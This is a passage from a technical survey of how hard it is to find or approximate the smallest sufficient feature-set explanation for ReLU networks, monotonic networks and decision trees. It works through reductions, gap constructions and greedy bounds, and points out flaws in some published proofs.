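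### What a cheap check is worth

Although checking a candidate is easy here, the theorem rules out essentially the same approximation factor as for probabilistic explanations. The search is again the hard part, because nearly all sets fail in the padded network, and a failure gives almost no information about where a satisfying assignment might be.

When the minimum is very small, we can find it by choosing a constant c and running the network on every set of at most c features. If any of these sets are sufficient, the smallest of them is a minimum set. If none are, the minimum is at least c + 1, so returning all n features gives a factor of at most n/(c+1). With 1,000 features and c = 2, this takes 500,501 runs and guarantees a factor of about 333. This is consistent with the theorem, because for any fixed c, n^(1−ε) is smaller than n/(c+1) once n is large enough. The same method does not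 carry over to exact sufficiency for general networks, where checking even the empty set is coNP-hard.

Deleting features one at a time can perform as badly here as it does for exact sufficiency. If Φ is satisfiable but false when all its variables are true, a method that tries to delete the padding features first keeps all 160,000 of them, even though 20 or fewer features would be enough.

### Removing features instead of keeping them

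Conversely, we can ask for the fewest features whose replacement by the reference changes the decision. *CIDR* (2023) calls this the minimum feature removal problem and credits its formal definition to El Harzli, Cuenca Grau and Horrocks. These features form a contrastive set, which is a set that can flip the decision when only its members change.

For a yes-or-no classifier, keeping features and removing them are the same problem with the two inputs exchanged. If x has output 1 and z has output 0, keeping a set S from x and filling in the rest from z gives the same input as starting from z and changing S to its values in x. So S is sufficient for x against the reference z exactly when replacing S flips the decision at z, with x as the reference. The padded network therefore has the same gap for removal. At the all-zeros input, the smallest number of features that must change to 1 to flip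 the decision is at most t if Φ is satisfiable and exactly m if it isn't, so approximating the smallest removal set within a factor of n^(1−ε) is also NP-hard.

El Harzli, Cuenca Grau and Horrocks (2022), in *Cardinality-Minimal Explanations for Monotonic Neural Networks*, ask whether the problem becomes tractable for monotonic networks, in which raising a feature never lowers the output score. Monotonicity here is a property of the network, not of the sets as in the earlier sections. If such a network outputs 1 and any change to the free features can alter that output, then setting them all to their lowest values will alter it. A set is therefore exactly sufficient if it is sufficient against the reference in which every feature has its lowest value. If the output is 0, the reference uses the highest values instead. One run of the network is thus enough to check exact sufficiency, and the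 minimum-set problem for yes-or-no features drops from Σ₂ᵖ to NP.

El Harzli and colleagues prove that both the keeping and the removing problem remain NP-complete for monotonic networks built from step units, which jump from 0 to 1 at a threshold. They then present a greedy algorithm that, they argue, finds minimum sets in polynomial time under three conditions:

- All weights are non-negative, although the constants added to the weighted sums may have any sign.
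- Every activation function is continuous, non-decreasing and differentiable almost everywhere, as ReLU is.
- Every feature has a lowest and a highest value.

For an input with output 1, the removal algorithm sets each feature on its own to its lowest value and records the resulting score. It then removes features cumulatively, starting with those whose individual removal gave the lowest scores, until the decision changes. This takes at most about 2n runs. The version for sufficient sets starts with all features at their lowest values and restores them in order of how much each one raises the score on its own.

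### Why the greedy algorithm can miss the minimum

A network with four features satisfies all three conditions and defeats the algorithm. Its score is

2 × relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + relu(x₃ + x₄ − 1),

and it outputs 1 when the score is above 1/2. At the all-ones input the score is 3. Setting features 1 and 3 to 0 makes both terms 0 and flips the decision, so two features are enough. On its own, removing feature 1 or 2 lowers the score to 1, and removing feature 3 or 4 lowers it to 2. The algorithm therefore removes features 1 and 2 first, although the second of these removals achieves nothing, and needs a third feature to finish. If the first term is an AND of 998 features instead of two, the algorithm returns 999 features, and the minimum is still 2.

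The correctness proof depends on a lemma that the relative influence of two features is the same at every input. According to the lemma, each partial derivative of the score equals a constant for that feature times a factor shared by all features. This is true for a single unit, where the constants are the weights. The step to deeper networks assumes that every hidden unit weights the features in the same proportions, which is generally false. In the example, feature 2 ranks ahead of feature 3 at the start but has no influence once feature 1 is gone.

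A better algorithm could not repair the result unless P = NP. Any graph can be turned into a network with one feature per vertex and, for each edge between u and v, a hidden unit relu(x_u + x_v − 1). The score is the sum of these units. At the all-ones input it equals the number of edges, and setting a feature to 0 removes its vertex's edges from the count. If the network outputs 1 when the score is above 1/2, a removal set must include an endpoint of every edge, so the smallest one is a minimum vertex cover, which is NP-hard to find. If the threshold is instead just below k(k−1)/2, a set of k features is sufficient exactly when its vertices form a clique, because only a clique has that many edges among k vertices. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and meets all three conditions.

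The claimed algorithm also conflicts with the hardness of monotone circuits, which consist of AND and OR gates without NOT. A ReLU unit with its output capped at 1 is continuous and non-decreasing, and it computes OR when given a sum of zeros and ones. Such units can form any monotone circuit using non-negative weights, so an algorithm that was correct under the three conditions would find minimum sets for all monotone circuits. The networks in El Harzli and colleagues' own hardness proof are of this kind. Their features stand for sets, and their hidden units check whether the chosen sets cover every element of a list. These networks use step units, but capped units can replace them on inputs of 0 and 1 without changing any decision.

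*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) surveys the complexity of finding the smallest change that flips a decision. It still lists monotonic classifiers among the few models for which this is easy, but the graph network is a counterexample when the size of a change is the number of features it alters.

Weaker guarantees hold for monotonic networks. El Harzli and colleagues note that earlier work had already shown how to find subset-minimal sufficient sets in polynomial time. Their greedy algorithm always returns valid sets, though not always the smallest. A removal set of one or two features is always the smallest possible, because the algorithm tries each feature alone before combining any.

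The experiments used networks kept monotonic by setting negative weights to 0 after each training step. On loan data with 28 features, the removal sets had 1.8 features on average and took about 1.5 seconds to compute. On blog data with 276 features, changing one feature was always enough. Many of these removal sets must be minimum sets, because none can have fewer than one feature. The sufficient sets for the loan data averaged 27.6 of the 28 features, and we cannot tell from the experiments whether smaller ones exist.

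## Explanations that hold for every setting of the other features

The probabilistic and baseline proofs do not carry over to exact sufficiency. In both proofs, leaving a variable's features out of the explanation makes that variable false in the formula, but under exact sufficiency a left-out feature may take either value.

The padded formula from the baseline proof is an OR of Φ and an AND of m padding features. Assume Φ is false at the all-ones input. Fixing variables of Φ at 1 then cannot guarantee the formula's output, because the remaining variables may also all be 1, which makes Φ false. Only fixing all m padding features guarantees the output, so the smallest explanation has size m whether or not Φ is satisfiable, and the gap disappears. Exact sufficiency is monotone, meaning that a sufficient set stays sufficient when features are added, so no proof for this case can depend on explanations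 that must leave certain features out.

### A minimum of 1 or at least 8,001

Another construction gives a wide gap that is easy to check by hand. Let Φ be a formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF), which is an AND of clauses, each of them an OR of variables or negated variables. The network computes

f = w AND NOT Φ(u₁, …, u_t),

where w is a feature and each variable uᵢ is the XOR of r features of its own. An XOR is 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. If even one of the r features is free, it can still set uᵢ to either value, whatever the other r − 1 are.

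In the input we want to explain, w is 1 and the other features make Φ false, so the output is 1. We can easily find such an input by picking one clause and making every literal in it false.

If Φ is unsatisfiable, NOT Φ is always true and f equals w. Feature w alone is then exactly sufficient, so the smallest explanation has size 1.

If Φ is satisfiable, a sufficient set must still contain w, because w = 0 makes the output 0. It must also contain all r features of at least one variable. Otherwise every variable has a free feature, and the free features can be set to produce a satisfying assignment, which makes the output 0. The smallest sufficient set therefore has at least r + 1 features.

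With 20 variables and r = 8,000, the network has 160,001 features, and the smallest explanation has either 1 feature or at least 8,001. An algorithm with approximation factor n^0.75, which is just above 8,000 here, would return at most 8,000 features in the first case and more in the second, so it would decide whether Φ is satisfiable.

The same works for every ε between 0 and 1. The number of features is n = tr + 1, and because the exponent 1 − ε is below 1,

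n^(1−ε) < (tr)^(1−ε) + 1.

The right-hand side is at most r + 1 when r ≥ t^((1−ε)/ε). This bound on r is polynomial in t for a fixed ε, so no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the minimum exactly sufficient set within a factor of n^(1−ε) unless P = NP. For t = 20, the bound is 20³ = 8,000 when ε = 1/4, the value used above, and 20⁹, about 5 × 10¹¹, when ε = 0.1. Allowing extra running time that depends on the size of the explanation would not help either, because the minimum in the unsatisfiable case is 1.

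The XORs are essential because, without them, we could keep Φ false by holding fixed only the variables of the one clause that the input makes false. If each clause has three variables, that explanation would need four features, including w. With the XORs, it needs 3r + 1 features, so for such formulas the minimum in the satisfiable case is between 8,001 and 24,001.

ReLU units compute an XOR cheaply. If s is the sum of the r features, then

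relu(s) − 2 relu(s − 1) + 2 relu(s − 2) − 2 relu(s − 3) + …,

with r terms in all, rises to 1 at s = 1, returns to 0 at s = 2, and continues in the same zigzag. One hidden layer of r units per variable is enough, so the number of layers does not grow with r.

### What one verifier call settles

Approximating the smallest explanation is hard for these networks only because it is hard to check whether a feature set is sufficient. A verifier is a program that decides whether a given feature set is exactly sufficient for a given network and input. We can use it to check {w}. If {w} is sufficient, it is a minimum set. If it is not, the minimum is at least 8,001, so returning all 160,001 features is within a factor of 20. One call to the verifier therefore lowers the approximation factor from thousands to below 20.

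Checking whether a set of features is such an explanation is coNP-complete, as Barceló and colleagues showed, so no polynomial-time verifier works for all networks unless P = NP. The check can be hard even when there are very few possible explanations. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies ReLU networks with a single input, a real number between 0 and 1, for which the only possible explanations are the empty set and the full set. Deciding whether every input satisfies a given condition on the output is still coNP-complete for these networks, even if no hidden layer has more than four units.

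The proof encodes a truth assignment as the base-4 digits of one number, with 1 for "true" and 3 for "false", so the assignment true, false, true becomes 0.131, or 29/64. Successive layers read off the digits and check the clauses. A ReLU network is continuous and can't jump between values, so the encoding leaves gaps between the numbers that start with 1 and those that start with 3. Another part of the network detects inputs that are not close to any valid encoding. With one unit per layer, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. For two and three units per layer, the complexity over all real inputs is still open.

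Practical verifiers often succeed on the networks that people give them, so we may ask how much of the hardness would remain if checking were always easy. With a perfect verifier, we could also check networks of our own design, and this would let us find minimum sets under baseline sufficiency. For an input x and a reference z, we build a network with one switch per feature. Each switch selects the feature's value in x or its value in z, and the network outputs 1 exactly when the original decision survives and at most k switches point to x. For k below n, the output is 0 when all switches point to x. We ask the verifier whether the empty set is sufficient for that setting, which means that the output is 0 for every setting of the switches. If it isn't sufficient, some setting gives output 1, so a baseline-sufficient set of at most k features exists. Repeating this for different k gives the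 minimum size, and fixing the switches one at a time then finds the set.

The trick fails for exact sufficiency because the new network would have to check every setting of the free features to determine whether a choice of switches gives a sufficient explanation. That check is itself a verification problem.

### Shortest Implicant Core

Approximating the smallest exactly sufficient set remains hard even with a perfect verifier. Bassan and colleagues state that, for every ε > 0, approximating it within a factor of n^(1/2−ε) is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for ReLU networks. This factor is smaller than the n^(1−ε) from the XOR construction, but the problem is shown to be hard for a higher complexity class.

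They start from a problem called Shortest Implicant Core, which is about formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF). A DNF formula is an OR of terms, where each term is an AND of literals and a literal is a variable or its negation. An implicant is a set of literals that, when all are true, make the formula true whatever values the other variables take. The input is a DNF formula and one of its implicants, called the core, and the task is to find the smallest subset of the core that is still an implicant.

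Take the formula

φ = (z AND a AND b) OR (NOT z AND c AND d)

with the core a, b, c, d. If all four are true, φ is true for either value of z. If we drop c or d, setting z and the dropped variable to false makes φ false, and if we drop a or b, the same happens with z true. The answer is therefore the complete core, with four literals.

An explanation of the corresponding network may also use z. If z is 1 in the input, holding z, a and b fixed is enough. If z is 0, holding z, c and d fixed is enough. So the network has an explanation with three features for either value of z, while the answer to the formula problem is four.

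### Copying the variables outside the core

For the exact problem, Barceló and colleagues removed this shortcut with their copying construction, in which the versions of the formula share the core variables but have separate copies of all the others. With five copies of z in the example, the shortcut must include all five plus two core features, seven in total, so the minimum is now four, the correct value.

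The number of copies matters more for approximation than for the exact problem. Deciding whether the core has an implicant of at most k literals requires only k + 1 copies, because a set of k features cannot include copies from every version. The published proof by Bassan and colleagues also uses k + 1 copies, but an approximation algorithm may return more than k features, and these can include copies from every version.

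The formula

(NOT z) OR (a₁ AND a₂ AND … AND a₁₀₀₀)

shows what can go wrong. With the variables a₁ to a₁₀₀₀ as the core, the smallest implicant within the core has 1,000 literals. For k = 10 the proof makes 11 copies of z, all 0 in the input. Holding these 11 features makes every version of the formula true, so the network's minimum is 11. The formula problem had a gap between 10 and 1,000, and the network has only a gap between 10 and 11.

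Increasing the number of copies of each variable outside the core to v + 1 fixes the proof, where v is the number of variables in the formula. A sufficient set that includes a copied variable from every version has at least v + 1 features, which is more than the whole core. Any smaller sufficient set includes none from at least one version, so its core features form an implicant. The minimum size is therefore the same for the network and the formula.

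The XOR from the first construction would achieve the same result without repeating the formula. If each outside variable is the XOR of v + 1 features, fixing its value requires fixing all v + 1 features, so a smaller explanation leaves all the outside variables free.

Copying is also what halves the exponent. The network has at most v(v + 1) features, which is no more than 2v², while the sizes of the explanations stay as they were. An algorithm with factor n^(1/2−ε) for networks would therefore approximate the formula problem within

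(2v²)^(1/2−ε) < 2 × v^(1−2ε),

and this is below v^(1−ε) as soon as v exceeds 2^(1/ε). The formula problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard to approximate within v^(1−ε), so the network problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard to approximate within n^(1/2−ε).

For a formula with 1,000 variables, half of them in the core, 501 copies of each outside variable would be enough, and the network would have 251,000 features. The smallest implicant has between 1 and 500 literals, so no gap can exceed a factor of 500. This limit is half the number of variables in the formula, but only about the square root of the number of features in the network.

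### How the formula problem gets its gap

Bassan and colleagues credit the factor for Shortest Implicant Core to a 1999 paper by Umans. According to Dick and Umans (2009), in *Improved inapproximability factors for some Σp2 minimization problems*, that paper proved hardness for factors of the form n^δ with a fixed positive δ. Reaching the exponent 1 − ε requires combining its reduction with a construction that Ta-Shma, Umans and Zuckerman published in 2007. The combined theorem rests on no unproven assumption. Here n is the total length of the formula and its core, which is at least the number of variables, so the theorem also covers the factor v^(1−ε) used above.

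The reduction starts from the standard Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem of deciding, for a formula φ(x, y) with two groups of variables, whether some setting of x makes it true for every setting of y. An explanation should encode the choice of x, and the settings of the free features should encode the settings of y.

The obvious encoding again uses a pair of features for each variable in x, and an explanation includes one feature from each pair. With 100 variables, such an explanation has 100 features. An explanation could also include all 200 features. This set is sufficient even if no good choice of x exists, because the whole core is always an implicant and adding features never makes a sufficient set insufficient. The smallest explanation is therefore at most twice as large when no good choice exists as when one does.

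A much wider gap needs an encoding in which holding many choices at once requires many features. Umans (2006), in *Optimization Problems in the Polynomial-Time Hierarchy*, describes such encodings as error-correcting codes built from dispersers. A disperser is a sparse set of links between two groups of points, left and right, in which any large enough collection of left points together links to nearly all the right points. Here the left points are the possible settings of x, the right points are features, and each setting is encoded by the features it links to.

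If some setting of x is good, the features of its code then form a short explanation. Now suppose no setting is good. A set that leaves out more than a small share of the features can contain the complete codes of only a few settings, because a larger collection of settings would link to nearly all the features. Each of these few settings fails against some y. The reduction includes enough copies of the y variables, polynomially many, to use a separate copy against each setting, so the set is not sufficient. Any sufficient set must therefore contain nearly all the features. Better dispersers give shorter codes relative to the number of features, and so a larger exponent.

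### What an approximation with verifier calls would imply

Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm with access to a verifier could approximate the smallest explanation within a factor of n^(1/2−ε). Each verifier call answers a coNP question, so an NP oracle could replace the verifier. Because the approximation problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, polynomial-time algorithms with an NP oracle could then solve every problem in Σ₂ᵖ.

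Complexity theorists consider this very unlikely, because it would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, the sequence of classes that extends NP and Σ₂ᵖ by adding more rounds of choice and reply. The next class, for example, contains questions about whether some choice exists such that every reply has a good counter-reply. An algorithm with an NP oracle can always swap its "yes" and "no" answers. If such algorithms solved all of Σ₂ᵖ, we could always rewrite a question of the form "does some choice work against every reply?" in the form "does every choice have a reply that works?" In a longer question, we could then repeatedly swap two neighbouring rounds and merge neighbouring rounds of the same kind until only two were left, so all the higher classes would collapse to the second level.

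So finding a nearly minimum set would be intractable in the worst case even with an instant, perfect verifier. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) draws the same conclusion for exact minimum sets and adds that the number of verifier calls must be exponential in the worst case. The collapse argument supports a slightly weaker claim, that no polynomial number of calls is enough. An exponential lower bound would need a stronger assumption.

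The proof doesn't settle whether a verifier could help to reach factors between about n^(1/2) and n. The loss in the exponent comes from the copies, so a better translation might avoid it, but this isn't certain. Dick and Umans study a related problem where n^(1/2) is the correct threshold. Given a DNF formula that depends on all its variables, the task is to choose a subset of its terms that is equivalent to the whole formula and has as few literals as possible. Approximating this within n^(1/2−ε) is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, but a randomised algorithm with an NP oracle achieves a factor of order n^(1/2).

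If the formula has at least n^(1/2) variables, the algorithm returns the original formula, which has length n. Any equivalent formula must mention all the variables, so the original is at most n^(1/2) times as long as the shortest one. If the formula has fewer variables, the algorithm builds a new one by repeatedly adding the term that covers the most new satisfying assignments per literal. This greedy method gives a formula that is longer than the shortest one by a factor at most proportional to the logarithm of the number of assignments, and hence at most proportional to the number of variables. Dick and Umans found the result somewhat surprising, since it had been natural to expect an exponent of 1 − ε for every problem in this family.

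### Additive networks, where a verifier is enough

For some networks, the only hard part is checking whether a set of features is sufficient. A neural additive model has a separate small network for each feature and adds their outputs. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) proves that a minimum exactly sufficient set for such a model can be found in polynomial time with an NP oracle, and that the number of oracle calls grows at most linearly with the length of the model's description.

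The ranking that solves the problem for a single linear unit works here too, because the losses from leaving features out add up. If the decision depends on a high score, each loss is the feature's current contribution minus the lowest value its small network can output.

Finding each loss still requires a verifier. Bournez and colleagues prove that even estimating the lowest output of a one-input network to within a certain constant is NP-hard when its layers have four units. For additive models, the checks are therefore hard but the search is easy, which is the reverse of baseline sufficiency.

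The search can become hard even when features interact only in groups of limited size. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* considers models that add up small networks, each using up to k features, and proves that for some constant k the minimum-set problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, as it is for networks in general. The theorem is about finding the exact minimum, so it does not rule out approximation for these models.

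### From binary to continuous features

The proofs so far use features that are 0 or 1, but pixel brightness and most measurements are continuous. The translation from logic to ReLU units is faithful only at 0 and 1. The formula

(x OR y) AND (NOT x OR NOT y) AND (x OR NOT y) AND (NOT x OR y)

is unsatisfiable, yet its ReLU version outputs 1 at x = y = 1/2. Each OR unit receives a sum of 1 there and outputs 1, so the AND unit does too. A set that is sufficient for all binary values can therefore fail for real ones.

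Bassan and colleagues repair this by measuring how far each feature is from a binary value. The quantity

d(t) = | |t − 1/2| − 1/2 |

is the distance from t to the nearer of 0 and 1. For example, d(0.2) = 0.2, d(1.3) = 0.3, and d is 0 only at 0 and 1. ReLU units can compute it because |t| = relu(t) + relu(−t). (The printed formula has a minus sign in place of the plus, which would give t instead of |t|.)

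The new network adds each feature's distance from the nearer of 0 and 1 to the original network's output, and keeps the original decision whenever the total is above 0. The decision can then change only if every feature is exactly 0 or 1 and the original network outputs 0. So a set is sufficient over all real values exactly when it was sufficient over the binary ones. The number of features stays the same, so the factor n^(1/2−ε) carries over.

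In the modified network, the inputs that flip the decision are isolated points, and changing a feature even slightly restores it. The hardness does not depend on these points, because a small change to the construction removes them. Let L be a bound on how much the old output can change when the features move by a total distance of 1. We multiply the sum of the distances by L, add the old output, and keep the decision if the total is at least 1/2. If the nearest binary input has output 1, the total is at least 1, so the decision stays. If it has output 0, the decision flips throughout a small region around that input.

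With continuous features, a counterexample might need numbers with too many digits to serve as a short proof that a set is insufficient. Bassan and colleagues instead use a list of the active ReLU units as the proof, a method from earlier work on network verification. Fixing which units are active makes the network linear, so linear programming can determine in polynomial time whether a counterexample with that pattern exists. Checking whether a set is sufficient therefore remains in coNP, and the argument about the collapse of the hierarchy applies without change.

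In one variant, the other features may move only a limited distance. The proof for this variant sets that distance above 1, so every feature can still move from 0 to 1. As written, the proof doesn't cover the small changes that matter in practice, such as 1% of the brightness range. An extra first layer extends it to these changes by multiplying each feature's deviation from the input by 100, so that a change of 0.01 has the effect of a change of 1. The problem is therefore equally hard for any fixed distance, though for smaller distances the proof uses networks that are more sensitive to changes in their input.

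## Shallow networks and decision trees

The networks in the earlier proofs have several layers, but Barceló and colleagues note that all their lower bounds for neural networks already hold for a small, fixed number of layers. In fact, one hidden layer is enough. For decision trees, which people usually regard as easy to interpret, the problem is easier under some definitions of sufficiency but not all.

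### Hitting sets in one hidden layer

In the hitting set problem, we get a list of sets and must choose as few elements as possible so that every listed set contains at least one of them. To turn this into a network, we use one feature per element and one hidden unit per listed set S_j:

h_j = relu(1 − the sum of the features in S_j)

The network outputs 1 when h₁ + … + h_m is less than 1/2, where m is the number of sets. We explain the network's decision on the input in which every feature is 1. On this input, all the units are 0, so the output is 1.

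If an explanation contains at least one feature from every listed set, the sum in every unit is at least 1, so all the units stay at 0 and the decision cannot change. If it contains no feature from one of the sets, setting that set's features to 0 raises its unit to 1 and flips the decision. A set of features is therefore exactly sufficient if and only if it is a hitting set. The argument also holds when features can take any value between 0 and 1. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) uses the same correspondence between small explanations and hitting sets in one of its reductions.

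Take five features and the sets {1,2}, {2,3}, {3,4} and {4,5}. The hidden units are

- h₁ = relu(1 − x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = relu(1 − x₂ − x₃)
- h₃ = relu(1 − x₃ − x₄)
- h₄ = relu(1 − x₄ − x₅)

| Features held at 1 | Units that can still reach 1 | Exactly sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | h₁, h₄ | no |
| 2 and 3 | h₄ | no |
| 2 and 4 | none | yes |
| 1, 3 and 5 | none | yes |

No single feature belongs to both {1,2} and {4,5}, so {2,4} is a minimum set. The set {1,3,5} is subset-minimal but has one more feature.

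Checking whether a set of features explains the decision takes one run of the network, with all other features set to 0. The hardness comes entirely from searching for a small set, so a perfect verifier would not help.

### A logarithmic factor

The clique network in the section on baselines showed that finding the exact minimum is NP-hard with one hidden layer. Hitting sets also give a bound on approximation, because researchers know precisely how well polynomial-time algorithms can approximate them. They usually state these results for set cover, which is the same problem with the roles of sets and elements exchanged. Here, each feature covers the hidden units it can keep at 0, and we want to cover all m units with as few features as possible.

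Dinur and Steurer proved in *Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition* (2013) that approximating set cover within a factor of (1 − ε) ln m is NP-hard for every ε > 0. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the minimum exactly sufficient set of a ReLU network with one hidden layer of m units within this factor. Feige had earlier proved the same factor for set cover under the stronger assumption that some problems in NP need clearly more than polynomial time. According to *A Chronology of Set Cover Inapproximability Results* (2021), still earlier work ruled out a factor of c log m only for c below 1/4, or below 1/2 if we also assume that randomised algorithms are too slow.

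A greedy algorithm essentially matches the bound. It repeatedly adds the feature that hits the most sets not yet hit. Suppose the minimum is k. The k features of a minimum set together hit all the remaining sets, so at least one of them hits a fraction 1/k or more. After t steps, the number of sets left is at most

m × (1 − 1/k)^t < m × e^(−t/k),

which is at most 1 when t reaches k ln m. Because the first inequality is strict, no set is left at that point. The algorithm therefore returns at most k ln m features, rounded up.

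In the example, this bound is 2 ln 4 ≈ 2.8, or three features after rounding. The algorithm can return three, because features 2, 3 and 4 each hit two sets at the start, so it may pick feature 3 first. The sets {1,2} and {4,5} then remain, and they share no feature, so it needs two more.

The logarithmic factor is much smaller than n^(1−ε). With a million hidden units, ln m is about 13.8, whereas n^0.9 is about 250,000 for a million features. If five features are enough, the greedy algorithm returns at most 70. It does so well because every feature it adds measurably reduces the number of sets still to hit. A search in the padded networks of the earlier proofs gets almost no such feedback.

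### When nobody has listed the sets

When sufficiency is exact, finding a smallest sufficient explanation is always a hitting set problem. The sets to hit are the contrastive sets, which are sets of features whose values can be changed to flip the decision. If an explanation contains no feature from some contrastive set, it is not sufficient, because changing the features in that set can still flip the decision. Conversely, if an explanation is not sufficient, some change to the features outside it flips the decision, and the changed features form a contrastive set that the explanation misses.

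We can read the relevant sets directly from the weights in the networks above, but not in a general network, which may also have exponentially many of them. With 2ⁿ sets, the greedy bound would be a factor of about 0.69n, barely better than returning all n features.

*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) describes a method that finds the sets one at a time. It starts with an empty list, computes a smallest hitting set for the list, and uses a verifier to check whether that hitting set is sufficient. If it isn't, the verifier's counterexample gives a new set to add to the list. In the five-feature example, the first counterexample might change features 1 and 2. The method could then try {2}, get {3,4} as the next set, and try {2,4}, which is sufficient.

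The answer is then a minimum set, even though the method never found {2,3} or {4,5}. Every sufficient set must contain an element of every set on the list, so none can be smaller than the list's smallest hitting set. The guarantee is exact, but the list may become exponentially long, and each round solves an NP-hard hitting set problem as well as calling the verifier.

### The large factor with one hidden layer

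The logarithm comes from the hitting set encoding, not from shallow networks in general. There, lowering a feature can only push the decision in one direction. If the weights may have both signs, a network with one hidden layer can also compute the padded formula from the section on baselines, Φ OR (v₁ AND … AND v_p).

Suppose Φ is an AND of L clauses. We use one hidden unit per clause,

relu(1 − the sum of the clause's literals),

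where a negated variable NOT u counts as 1 − u. The unit is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. One more unit computes the AND of the padding features. The network outputs 1 when

(number of false clauses) − L × (padding unit) < 1/2.

This holds exactly when Φ is true or all the padding features are 1. It is therefore NP-hard to approximate the minimum baseline-sufficient set within a factor of n^(1−ε), even for networks with one hidden layer.

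Exact sufficiency takes more work, because the construction with the gap between 1 and r + 1 replaces each variable by an XOR of r features. Let each clause have three variables, and let a, b and c be the numbers of features equal to 1 in their three groups. We combine them into one number:

N = a + (r + 1)b + (r + 1)²c

N determines a, b and c, as a number determines its digits, so it determines whether the clause is false. A constant plus a weighted sum of relu(N), relu(N − 1), relu(N − 2) and so on can take any values at the whole numbers, so fewer than (r + 1)³ units, all in one layer, can compute whether the clause is false. With the extra feature w from that construction, the network outputs 1 when L × w plus the number of false clauses is at least L + 1. This requires w = 1 and at least one false clause, so the network computes w AND NOT Φ, as before.

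Approximating the smallest explanation within a factor of n^(1−ε) is therefore NP-hard for exact sufficiency too, although the network needs about 5 × 10¹¹ units per clause when r = 8,000. The probabilistic proof needs far fewer, because each of its variables is an AND of only a few copies. With seven copies, 511 units per clause are enough.

### Decision trees under the three definitions

A decision tree tests one feature at a time and follows the branch for its value until it reaches a leaf, which gives the class. The function (x₁ AND x₂) OR NOT x₃ from the first section has a tree with four leaves. It tests x₃ first and outputs 1 if x₃ = 0. Otherwise it tests x₁ and outputs 0 if x₁ = 0. If x₁ = 1, it tests x₂ and outputs its value.

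The smallest baseline-sufficient set is easy to find for a decision tree. To reach a particular leaf, we must hold the features where its path agrees with the input but not the reference, and leave out those where it agrees only with the reference. If the path needs a value that neither has, the leaf can't be reached. We can compute the set of held features for every reachable leaf with the right class and take the smallest. At the input (1,1,0) with the reference (0,1,1), the leaf for x₃ = 0 requires holding feature 3, and the leaf for x₃ = x₁ = x₂ = 1 requires holding feature 1, so the minimum size is 1. This agrees with a theorem by Barceló and colleagues that the fewest changes that flip a tree's decision can be found in polynomial time, since keeping and removing features are the same problem with the input and the reference exchanged.

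Exact sufficiency becomes a hitting set problem whose sets we can list. For every leaf of the opposite class, we must hold fixed at least one feature whose value in the input differs from its value on the path to that leaf. In the example, the two leaves with output 0 give the sets {1,3} and {2,3}. The subset-minimal hitting sets are {3} and {1,2}, the same two explanations found earlier.

Each opposite leaf contributes one set, so the greedy algorithm runs in polynomial time. For a tree with 1,000 such leaves, it returns fewer than eight times the minimum number of features. Barceló and colleagues proved that finding the exact minimum is NP-complete even for trees, by a reduction from a domination problem on directed graphs. But under exact sufficiency, trees have an approximation guarantee that general networks lack.

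Probabilistic sufficiency is also easy to check. Each input reaches only one leaf of the tree, so we can add up the probabilities of the leaves with the right class to get an exact answer without sampling. Holding feature 1 in the example gives 1/2 for the leaf x₃ = 0 and 1/4 for the leaf x₃ = x₁ = x₂ = 1, for a total of 3/4.

Finding a small set is nevertheless hard. Bassan and colleagues cite a theorem by Arenas and colleagues that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds even a subset-minimal probabilistic explanation for every decision tree. If the explanation must be exactly sufficient instead, deleting features one at a time is enough to find a subset-minimal one.

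### Kozachinskiy's theorem

Kozachinskiy proved that the wide gap known for circuits also exists for decision trees. Unless satisfiability has a quasi-polynomial algorithm, the following holds for every ε > 0. No polynomial-time algorithm can take a decision tree with n features and an input and distinguish these two cases:

- Some set of at most n^ε features keeps the decision with probability at least 1 − ε.
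- No set of fewer than n − n^ε features keeps it with probability even ε.

A quasi-polynomial algorithm takes at most 2^((log n)^c) steps for some constant c, which is more than polynomial but far less than exponential. The theorem rules out every approximation factor n^(1−α) with α > 0.

The proof for circuits starts from satisfiability, which is trivial for a tree because some input gives output 1 exactly when some reachable leaf is labeled 1. Kozachinskiy instead starts from a stricter version of the hitting set problem, in which every listed set has k elements and the goal is to choose elements so that each set contains exactly one of them. Guruswami and Trevisan had proved that, for a suitable k, it is NP-hard to distinguish lists where some choice hits every set exactly once from lists where no choice hits more than half of the sets exactly once.

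### A small tree for one set

The explained input is again all ones, so an explanation holds each feature at 1 or leaves it random. Kozachinskiy represents chosen elements by random features and the others by held features. A set with exactly one chosen element then has exactly one random feature.

For each set, a small tree reads the set's k features and one extra feature z. It outputs 1 if exactly one of the k features is 0, or if all of them are 1 and z is 0. The probability that the tree outputs 1 depends on how many of the k features are free.

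| Free features in the set | z free | z held at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 5/8 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 7/16 | 3/8 |

When one feature and z are free, the feature is 0 half of the time, and the tree then outputs 1. In the other half, all k features are 1 and the output depends on z, so the tree outputs 1 half of that time. The total probability is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. Every other combination gives at most 5/8. The proof needs z because, as the last column shows, one free feature would do no better than two without z's contribution.

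### Choosing a set at random

A larger tree, L, must pick one of the m sets at random and run that set's small tree. The random choice has to come from features, and an explanation could fix some of those features at 1 to make L more likely to pick sets that the explanation hits exactly once.

Kozachinskiy uses an odd number of selector features to prevent this. If most of the selectors are 0, L outputs 1 at once. If most are 1, their pattern determines which small tree L runs, and the output is 1 with probability at most 3/4. An explanation that holds a selector at 1 makes the second case more likely, which lowers the probability that L outputs 1.

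When some choice hits every set exactly once, the corresponding explanation leaves all the selectors free. L then outputs 1 with probability

1/2 + 1/2 × 3/4 = 7/8.

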